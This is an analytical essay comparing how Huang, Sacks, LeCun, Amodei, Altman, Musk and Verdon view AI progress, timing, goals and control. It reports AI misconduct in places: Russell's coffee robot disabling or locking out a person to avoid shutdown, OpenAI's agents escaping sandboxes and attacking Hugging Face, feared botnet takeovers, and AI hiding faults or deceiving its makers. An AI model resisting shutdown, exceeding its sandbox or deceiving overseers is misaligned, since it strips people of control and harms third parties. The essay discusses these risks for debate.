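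Like Andreessen, Huang says that AI isn't alive. He told Quick that it has no consciousness and is "computers and software", and that people must know how it is built or they couldn't keep improving it. But earlier in the same conversation he had said that an engineer can't think of every way a product might malfunction, so companies have to try it out in the marketplace and fix what goes wrong. Engineers can know how they built something without knowing everything it will do. When Quick pointed out that an aeroplane can't decide to fly itself into the ground, Huang talked about guardrails and didn't deny that AI could make such a decision. Trial and error made cars and planes much safer, but it works only when accidents are small enough for people to learn from them and try again.

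### What the statements do for Nvidia

Nvidia benefits from each of these claims. If AI already does valuable work, customers have a reason to buy chips now. Huang told Quick that AI agents need about 1,000 times as much computation as earlier chatbots. If god AI is impossibly far off, there is less reason to leave AI to a few closely guarded laboratories, and more companies training their own models would mean more customers for Nvidia. In January Huang complained that some talk about the cost of AI was meant to scare everybody else out of the market.

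The same belief helps him argue for selling chips to China. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said that getting American technology into China was probably the industry's most important geopolitical issue. Selling chips to a rival country would look reckless if they could soon be used to build superintelligence, but it looks like ordinary trade if superintelligence is as far off as he thinks. He still accepts that the United States should get "the first, the most, and the best".

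If the end of humanity is nonsense, governments have less reason to slow AI down. Huang told Stratechery that he was surprised by how much influence doomers had gained in Washington, and that AI's falling popularity in polls was a real problem. He thinks the other side has interests too, because doom talk helps companies raise money and get rules that keep out competitors. Axios notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have pushed Washington hardest to take the risks seriously, are both major customers of his.

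None of this shows that Huang is wrong, and he is not against all regulation. He told Quick that self-driving cars should have to pass a test and get a licence, that governments should regulate AI in medical scanners as they regulate the scanners themselves, and that countries should agree not to use AI against each other. At the end of September, Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord on safety controls. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, reports that the company is also trying to prevent further break-ins by AI agents. So Huang thinks that AI can do serious harm, but that engineers can deal with it as they have dealt with other dangerous products.

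### Sacks and the take-off that did not come

David Sacks, an investor and podcaster, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. Reuters reported that he left to join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He co-chairs the council, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, and its members include Huang and Andreessen.

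On 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, he declared on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that the fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched. New Savanna's *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reprints the whole post. Sacks wrote that doomers had relied on a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said the opposite was happening:

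- The leading models had similar scores on standard tests.
- Companies kept overtaking each other, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off.
- Models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics, and no single model was becoming all-knowing.

Sacks concluded that the situation was "Goldilocks", meaning about right, because five large American companies were competing hard and open source models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the ability for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost. His own worst fear was an alliance of corporate and state power, which he thought competition made less likely. He added that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check what they produced. He admitted twice that things might change. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *David Sacks is correct*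 (2025).

Sacks's observations are good evidence that no rapid take-off had happened by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether one will happen. Doomers expect it to begin only when AI can do most of the work of AI research. Until then, a world heading for a fast take-off would look much the same as one heading for a slow take-off.

Suppose, for example, that two laboratories are six months apart and their models double in ability every year. The leader is then about 1.4 times ahead, and if the two release models at different times, the follower will sometimes have the better product. Now suppose that once AI can do AI research, ability doubles every month. When the follower reaches that point six months after the leader, the leader's models have doubled in ability six times and are 64 times ahead. The laboratories were six months apart all along, and Sacks would have seen them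 overtaking each other until shortly before the leader pulled away.

This doesn't make a fast take-off likely. It also gives some support to Andreessen's complaint that nobody can test the doomers' forecast, since that forecast is compatible with ordinary competition. A better test would measure how much AI research is already done by AI systems, and whether that is speeding the research up.

### The year after the post

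Most of what Sacks described continued into 2026. The three models that Andreessen praised to Joe Rogan in May came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By July, according to Axios, Chinese companies with powerful open source models were also rapidly becoming more competitive.

Other events fit his picture less well. Quick told Huang in May that the White House wanted to temporarily limit Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to a small group so that companies could protect themselves before hackers got it. Competition had not made the strongest abilities available to everyone. In July the White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi model by distilling Anthropic's technology, which means training on another model's output. If he was right, the models were close in ability partly because one company had copied another. Private models are hard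 to copy, so the gap could widen if the leading companies start to keep their best models private.

Sacks's account of what people still have to do has gone out of date fastest. Huang told Stratechery in March that all of Nvidia's software engineers use coding agents, and that many haven't written a line of code in a while. They still decide what the software should do, as Sacks described, but the agents do more of the work. Self-improvement no longer looks like a failed prediction either. Andreessen now lists it among AI's real advances, and Huang said at the All-In Summit that it could come from existing techniques, such as using AI to help write software. So far it hasn't let one company leave the others behind.

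Over time, Sacks also talked less about forecasts and more about the people who make them. By November 2025 he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much work on AI safety. According to Fortune, he said in August 2026 that Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Huang had asked for something similar in May, but only for self-driving cars.

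### Disagreeing about speed and disagreeing about the end

Sacks treated the rapid take-off as the foundation of the doomers' case. Some doomers expected one system to pull away suddenly, and anyone worried only for that reason should be a little less worried after a year of close competition. But other safety advocates never relied on a rapid take-off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the change would probably be gradual, with the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubled in a single year. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described how people might lose control even if no model pulled ahead of the others. They would hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, until people could no longer change course.

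Competition between companies may even make Christiano's scenario more likely, since a company that slows down to check its systems risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Sacks also quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" instead of a single dominant AGI. That balance works if each AI does what the people it is paired with want. If AI systems have goals their makers didn't intend, having many of them prevents a monopoly but doesn't restore human control.

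A slow take-off would give people more time to find and fix faults, which would make Huang's method of learning from mistakes more reasonable. Someone who expects a slow take-off may therefore want different policies from someone who expects a fast one, even if they agree that superintelligence is coming.

| Question | Huang in 2026 | Sacks in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Affirms: AI agents do productive work such as coding | Silent: praises "wondrous progress" but makes no comparison with skilled workers |
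| Timing | Affirms: AGI is here, on Fridman's definition | Silent: calls AGI overhyped but gives no date |
| Upper limit | Affirms: god AI will come "someday" | Silent: says no model has become godlike so far |
| Goals | Silent: AI is not alive or conscious, but he doesn't say whether it could pursue unintended goals | Silent: today's models don't set their own objectives; nothing about later ones |
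| Control | Denies: guardrails and other AIs will keep it in check | Denies: expects a balance of power between people who use AI |
| Size of effect | Affirms: it is reasonable to expect "the end of disease" | Silent: no comparison with electricity or the internet |

Huang's scores look more like a doomer's than Andreessen's did in 2023, but the resemblance is mostly verbal. His "AGI" might be an agent that gets lucky with one app, and his "someday" could be thousands of years away. He doesn't expect autonomous, superhuman AI soon, so the strong form of the shared-error claim fails for him.

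In 2025, Sacks was close to the soft sceptic Yglesias described, since he was enthusiastic about the products and thought AGI was overhyped. But he never said superintelligence was impossible, and everything he observed about the AI industry that summer could be correct even if superintelligence arrives in the 2030s.

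## Yann LeCun: today's language models overrated, human-level AI still to come

David Sacks admired the AI products of 2025 but thought AGI was overhyped. Yann LeCun thinks the products are overhyped too. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Unlike LeCun, Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about where it leads.

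LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company that has raised $1.03 billion from investors including Jensen Huang's Nvidia. According to Brown University (2026), he told an audience there that the AI industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would reach human-level intelligence. He called this "complete BS".

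### Why he counts as a booster

LeCun counts as a booster because of what he wants people to do about AI. In Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), a report on his 16 September talk in Paris, he opposes Dario Amodei's call to slow down and says governments should regulate uses of AI, such as health care and transport, through existing rules. He also campaigns for open source models. According to Observer, he said at the VivaTech conference in June that "democracy is in big trouble" if a handful of companies in Silicon Valley or China build everybody's AI assistants.

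LeCun is harsher about doomers than most boosters are. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, March 2024), he says that many doomers are doomers because they don't think people are fundamentally good. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls Amodei "completely deluded" and describes warnings from Amodei and Sam Altman as the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

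LeCun himself makes a version of the claim that boosters and doomers share an error. In June 2025 someone on Threads asked him whether Amodei was a doomer, a hyper or both. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he replied that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". Bender and Hanna say much the same about the whole industry, but they doubt the entire project of building general machine intelligence, while LeCun doubts only the method most companies have chosen.

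LeCun's low opinion of language models helps him sell an alternative, but he already expressed it while working at Meta, which was releasing language models of its own. The Decoder quotes him telling students in 2024 not to work on such models if they wanted to build the next generation of AI.

### What he thinks language models lack

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. LeCun grants that this works well for language. In Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* (February 2026), he says that the models are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports reasoning, but he objects that the method doesn't carry over to the physical world. A model can give every possible next word a probability because a dictionary is finite, but nobody can list everything that might happen next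 in a video of a busy street.

The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* describes a debate in which LeCun said a large model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. By the age of four, a child has read almost nothing but has taken in about as much data through the eyes, roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. The child understands gravity within months, and also understands that objects still exist when out of sight. LeCun says language models struggle with such things, so text alone can't be enough for human-level AI.

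This is good evidence that language models learn inefficiently, but weaker evidence that they can't reach human-level AI, since a company can compensate with more data and more computers. The byte count is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent as anyone else. LeCun's opponent in the debate, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule about leaving offspring produced complex animals. He pointed out that models were already solving Mathematical Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data.

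LeCun's alternative is a "world model", a system that learns how its surroundings behave and can predict what its own actions would do. His design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. When learning from a video of a car approaching a junction, for example, the system turns what it has seen so far into a compact description, then predicts the description of what comes next rather than every pixel. It can therefore learn to ignore moving leaves and keep track of the car. Once it can do this, it can predict the results of several possible actions and choose the one that best meets its objective.

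The Decoder reports that one such system from Meta, V-JEPA, showed a much better grasp of basic physics than leading language models that can also process images, and needed far less training data. That result came from LeCun's own colleagues, and understanding how objects move falls far short of human-level intelligence. At VivaTech, LeCun was cautious about how far world models could go, saying they could lead to much more intelligent systems, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

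### When he expects it

LeCun and Amodei differ most sharply on dates. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei said at Davos in January that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. LeCun said at VivaTech that nobody would have "a country of geniuses in a data center next year".

At the Paris talk, LeCun said language models are "pas un chemin viable" (not a viable path) to intelligence like ours. But he also said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually, though not in the next three years, which run to September 2029. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the autumn's warnings, wrote that employees of the leading laboratories believe AI could kill us all by the end of the decade. Taken literally, LeCun's forecast rules out a superior intelligence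 for nearly all of that period, but leaves it possible in the 2030s.

### A prediction from March 2025

On 19 March 2025, LeCun appeared on the Big Technology Podcast. In the transcript, the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asks him why AI has taken in all the world's knowledge without making scientific discoveries of its own, a question he credits to Dwarkesh Patel. According to a summary of the episode, *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), LeCun answered that language models can only retrieve and repeat what people already know, and that discovery also means asking new questions, which the models will never be able to do.

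Twenty months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of an argument. Others still had to check whether the code really stated the Riemann hypothesis and whether it contained a hidden assumption. Rubinstein ran checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, the result depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors.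 Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library also certified the statement and the proof.

This refutes the claim about retrieval, because there was no existing proof for Claude to look up. Claude also did some of the hard work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work on whole numbers. Claude worked out how far the new method had to go. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert on the parts Claude supplied, and that his explanation of them might make no sense.

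LeCun's other claim, about new questions, still holds. Riemann asked this question, and Alpöge decided how to approach it. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because software can check immediately whether a step is valid, while a biologist may wait months to find out whether an idea works. LeCun could also fairly say that a system that improves through feedback from Lean does more than predict text. But if every success shows that a system wasn't merely a language model, nothing could count against his view.

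Elon Musk said the result meant that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's reply of 22 November, in which he called it "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He pointed out that there are still no "level-5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. Other users objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

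LeCun is right that one proof, however famous, doesn't make a system better than the best people in nearly every field. But, as with Huang's "god AI", the doomers' argument doesn't require a system that can do everything; an AI can break into computers, for example, without being able to drive.

### Four steps to keeping control

LeCun is confident about control partly because today's models are weak, but he also has an argument about the smarter systems he expects to follow them. This argument goes further than Andreessen's claim that code can't have goals.

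1. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. A French article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), summarises his view that people have this wish because of how they evolved.
2. Engineers will give advanced systems precise objectives and build limits into them. Because a world model predicts the result of each action before choosing one, it can rule out any action whose predicted result breaks a limit. A hospital robot might have the objective of delivering medicine and a limit on how fast it may move near people.
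3. AI will improve gradually, passing the level of a rat and then a dog before it reaches ours. Engineers will therefore find faults while the systems are still weak, as they did with aircraft.
4. If someone builds a harmful AI anyway, other AIs will stop it.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2026) reconstruct the fourth step from LeCun's 2024 interview with Fridman, which they compare with one given by the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that an AI trying to manipulate you will have to get past your own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. He says that people have always found countermeasures to breakthroughs, and that no one will keep a decisive lead because breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry.

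The first step is the most convincing, but it addresses a fear few researchers have. In the second step, LeCun concedes that machines can pursue objectives, which Andreessen denies, and he wants to build such machines. The fourth step depends on the second, because your assistant protects you only if its makers have managed to make it act in your interest. A filter may also protect you well from persuasion but not from a new virus, and breakthroughs that spread quickly will reach attackers too.

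### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed the first two steps in a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook in autumn 2019. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which a person might switch off. If the robot can disable that person, he said, its best plan includes doing so, even though it feels no hatred and has no instinct to survive.

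Suppose a robot scores one point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch it off first. It can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it disables them, so a robot that only maximises its score will disable the person.

LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He also argued that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that people could add new safeguards when it behaved in ways they hadn't foreseen, much as they pass new laws. He thought a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it if both had similar computing power.

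The safeguards deal with Russell's example as he told it. If the robot loses ten points for hurting anyone, disabling the person leaves it with minus nine, so it won't. But it could still lock the door, which hurts nobody and raises its expected score from 0.99 to 1. Its owners would need another rule against that, and then perhaps one against hiding. LeCun is right that people can keep adding rules to a coffee robot, but a robot whose only goal is coffee has a reason to stop them, since some new rules would lower its score. Gradual development helps as long as the early robots that try to stop people are too weak to succeed.

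LeCun's answer also assumes that the builders are competent, but he has since said that they aren't. When Forlini asked him about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, he said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He added that many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may be right that such incidents are "totally preventable", but companies failed to prevent them with models he considers very limited, and he expects much more capable ones.

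### His scores

| Question | Score | What LeCun says |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Denies | Language models are strong in code, mathematics and law, but very limited overall |
| Timing | Silent | Not within three years; no date after that |
| Upper limit | Affirms | An intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge |
| Goals | Denies | Systems will pursue the objectives that engineers set |
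| Control | Denies | Built-in limits, gradual progress and other AIs will keep people in charge |
| Size of effect | Silent | Large benefits, but no comparison with electricity or the internet |

The score for present ability is the least certain, because his exceptions cover a lot of skilled work. In February he said that agents "cannot exist" unless they can predict the consequences of their actions, which he thinks language models can't do. Yet Nvidia's engineers already use coding agents built on such models, as Huang said. LeCun's claim makes sense only if he means reliable agents.

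The strong claim that boosters and doomers share the same error fails for LeCun on timing and goals. He expects machines to surpass us and is trying to build them, so he isn't one of Yglesias's superintelligence sceptics either. He disagrees with the doomers about which technology will get there, how soon, and whether people will stay in control. The disagreement about technology matters less than his attacks on language models suggest, since some safety advocates doubt those models too.

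As the Alliancy report points out, LeCun thinks only an AI superior to people could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that language models fall short partly because they don't understand the physical world. World models are supposed to have that understanding. If AMI Labs succeeds, he can no longer say that AI is too limited to be dangerous, and his case will depend entirely on the four steps.

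## Laboratory leaders and accelerationists who do expect superhuman AI

Yann LeCun expects machines to surpass humans eventually, but not within three years and not through language models. The leaders of the top AI laboratories expect it much sooner, mostly through language models. They also say it could end in catastrophe, so they sound like both boosters and doomers, and they best fit the claim that the two camps share a belief.

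In May 2023 several laboratory leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Axios names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Elon Musk did not sign it, but two months earlier he had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

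That sentence includes no probability, no date and no account of how AI would kill anyone, so a person who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have signed it. The signatories' essays are better evidence of what they expect.

### Dario Amodei's two futures

Amodei denies that he is a "doomer" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks most people underestimate both how radical the benefits of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at once.

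The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes Amodei's main prediction, that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doesn't think more intelligence would speed this up much, because experiments and clinical trials take time no matter how clever their designers are. Many doomers think a superintelligence would find ways around such delays.

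He published a darker sequel, "The Adolescence of Technology", in January 2026. According to Fortune, he wrote that powerful AI might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. According to Quartz, he also doubted that our political and social systems are mature enough to wield "almost unimaginable power".

Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier* by saying that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that people could lose control of it. He had decided over the summer that companies must slow down, partly because AI was speeding up AI development, and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

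Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't deceive or plan well enough to teach anyone much about controlling AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He therefore agrees with Andreessen's defenders about the systems of 2023 and with many doomers about those of 2026. Boosters by definition oppose slowing AI down, so he hasn't been one since September.

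### Sam Altman's gentle take-off

Sam Altman has said that superintelligence might arrive within "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024). In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he went further, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He expected the change to feel manageable. People would still love their families and swim in lakes, and they would get used to each new wonder before the next one came.

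Altman had given some of his reasons that February. He claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take 100 times. He also made two claims that would help justify continued spending. One was that the cost of any given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so what costs $100 today would cost about $1 in two years. The other was that each equal step up in intelligence is worth far more than the one before. The claims about resources and cost can be measured, but the claim about value is a forecast about the economy, and he has since admitted to misjudging how fast the economy would respond.

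Unlike Andreessen, Altman thinks AI can pursue the wrong goal. His example is a social media feed, which is extremely good at keeping you scrolling because it exploits your short-term preferences, even if you would rather do something else with your life. He wants researchers to solve this problem, called alignment, and then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone.

Altman has talked more about danger since then. In April 2026 he wrote on his blog that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, afirma que “el temor y la ansiedad* (2026). He said much the same at a conference in September, Constantin's *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (2026) reports. In a post that month, which insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reproduces, he named two ways AI could go very badly: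 "we could lose control of the future to AI", or one person, company or country could use AI to dominate everyone else.

Altman has not quite decided whether AI is a tool or an agent. He wrote in February 2025 that AGI was in one sense "just another tool" and in another sense the beginning of something different. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects AI's behaviour to become harder to predict as it advances. His warnings about losing the future to AI make sense only if AI is an agent, because people don't usually fear that from a tool.

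### Elon Musk

Musk has written less about AI but has warned about it for longer. In a 2018 documentary he said that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity if we were in the way, just as people building a road destroy an anthill without hating ants. He has put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 to 20 per cent. His company xAI builds the Grok models, and he predicts that AI and robots will create so much wealth that work becomes optional.

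When Amodei called for a slowdown, Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would make it harder for criminals to misuse the best models. It would do less about the danger that worries Amodei, because OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.

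### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism. Axios presents Andreessen as the movement's spokesman, but his 2023 essay doesn't discuss superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, who helped found e/acc in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, expects machines to surpass humans and looks forward to it. He is a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google and now runs Extropic, which designs AI chips. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023.

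Verdon argues from physics that the universe favours systems that capture and use energy well, first living things, then civilisations, and most recently markets and technology. He sees superhuman AI as the next step and thinks trying to stop it would be futile and harmful. The early accelerationists also wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

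This argument is weak because a process can be natural and still be bad for us. A forest fire also releases energy very efficiently. Doomers and some accelerationists might agree about what the machines can do but have different values. If machines replaced people, a doomer would call it the worst thing that ever happened, while some accelerationists might call it progress.

Verdon is also optimistic because he expects customers to reject AI that harms them, so competition will favour systems that do what people want. This argument works for faults that customers notice and suffer from themselves, but less well when the harm falls on somebody else, as it would if a company's agents took over strangers' computers.

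### How they score

| Question | Amodei | Altman | Musk | Verdon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Affirms: AI is passing people in "domain after domain" | Affirms: agents do "real cognitive work" | Affirms: superintelligence has arrived | Silent |
| Timing | Affirms: powerful AI perhaps by 2027 | Affirms: early superintelligence possibly by 2028 | Affirms: it is already here | Silent: no date |
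| Upper limit | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms | Affirms |
| Goals | Affirms: agents have already attacked targets nobody gave them | Affirms: alignment is still unsolved | Affirms: people could be the anthill | Silent: expects new kinds of mind but not unintended goals in particular |
| Control | Affirms: people could lose it, but careful builders can make the risk "very small" | Affirms: people could lose it | Affirms: 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe | Denies: competition will favour AI that serves people |
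| Size of effect | Affirms: a century of medicine in a decade | Affirms: it will "dwarf" steam and electricity | Affirms: work will become optional | Affirms: civilisation will use vastly more energy |

The strong form of the shared-error claim requires a yes on timing, upper limit and goals. Amodei, Altman and Musk say yes on all three, but they also say yes on control, the question that divides boosters from doomers in Bender's account. They are better examples of people who hold both positions than of two camps that share a belief. Verdon is much more purely a booster. He agrees with the doomers about the upper limit but has not committed himself on timing or goals.

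### Who should build it

The strongest pessimists agree with the laboratory leaders that superintelligence is possible and dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, argued in a 2025 book that nobody should build it, because if anyone does so with methods like today's, everyone will die.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, says that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what the builders do. He disagrees with people who treat building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the chance of losing control of a model, for example, depends on how carefully its builders train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe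 that nobody could build AI safely.

He also thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful. When a recruit turns down other laboratories, he asks the recruit to tell them which of Anthropic's safety practices influenced the decision. He says the other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have done so. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

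Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Anthropic's best practices are "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so the benefit of others copying them doesn't justify encouraging those others to race. He had made a similar complaint about Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, writing that by default things will not be fine.

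The main question is whether ordinary competence is enough to align a superintelligent system. If alignment is like making aircraft safe, testing, inspection and patience should work, and Amodei's "very small" risk is plausible. But if a superintelligent system could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, careful builders might do everything he recommends and still fail.

Altman and Amodei also disagree, though less sharply, about who should own superhuman AI. Altman wants to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible and, in Infobae's account, compares exclusive control of it to holding "the ring". He has also argued against building a single superintelligence, as Parekh (2026) notes in *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*. Amodei is more worried about which countries build it first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports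 that he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and do more to stop the theft of models. Verdon would let everybody build AI because he fears central control of it more than the technology itself.

### Were their forecasts inflated?

We can now check some of these people's predictions. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within 12. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026.

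In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, had written over 80 per cent of the code that engineers accepted into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. By this measure, Anthropic apparently hadn't reached 90 per cent eight months after Amodei's deadline. But Axios reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei claims only that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies".

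Anthropic measured the 80 per cent figure itself, and it sells the product. The figure also counts only the code Claude wrote, which leaves out the work of deciding what the code should do. An engineer might spend a morning deciding how a payment system should handle refunds and then have Claude write all 500 lines in ten minutes. The figure covers only one company, whose staff know the tool better than almost anyone, while Amodei seemed to be talking about code in general. He was wrong about the date, and probably more wrong outside the AI industry. Still, anyone who expected the share to stay in single digits was much further off.

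*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. When they graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, which they later revised to "more like 75%". At those rates, the 23 months would stretch to between 31 and 35, delaying the date by 8 to 12 months, to between November 2027 and March 2028.

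This grading is also limited because the forecasters marked their own work, and an average can hide the fact that some predictions were right and others badly wrong. The early part of the scenario mostly covers things like test scores and spending, which are easier to forecast than the later part, where AI improves itself and deceives its makers. A good grade for 2025 is therefore little evidence that the later part will happen.

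Musk's record on dates is worse. In April 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or at least within two years. In November 2026, seven months after the two years ended, he announced that superintelligence had arrived, which LeCun disputed.

Amodei's expected date for powerful AI has also slipped. He wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it could be one to two years away. Altman's has moved earlier. Counting from September 2024, 2,000 to 3,000 days would end between 2030 and 2032, but in February 2026, according to CIOL's *100 Million Users, a 2-Year AGI Timeline* (2026), he said that early versions of superintelligence might exist by 2028, though he added, "We could be wrong."

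OpenAI has made at least one forecast that was too cautious. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. A year later, a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a much larger discovery than OpenAI had forecast for 2026.

Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, Altman thought it would quickly upend the software industry. Three years later, he said he had underestimated how slowly companies and people change. He admitted that he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list, although his company makes an agent that could do much of this for him. Altman is now making Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI deployment in the economy is slow, despite having strong reasons to believe the opposite.

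So far, these forecasters have often expected new abilities several months to a year or so too early, and Altman expected the economy to change much faster than it did. That is a real bias, but their errors would have been much larger if they had believed in a technology that didn't exist. The forecasts that matter most to the doomers, about superintelligence and the loss of control, are for dates that haven't arrived, and being roughly right about code doesn't make anyone right about those.

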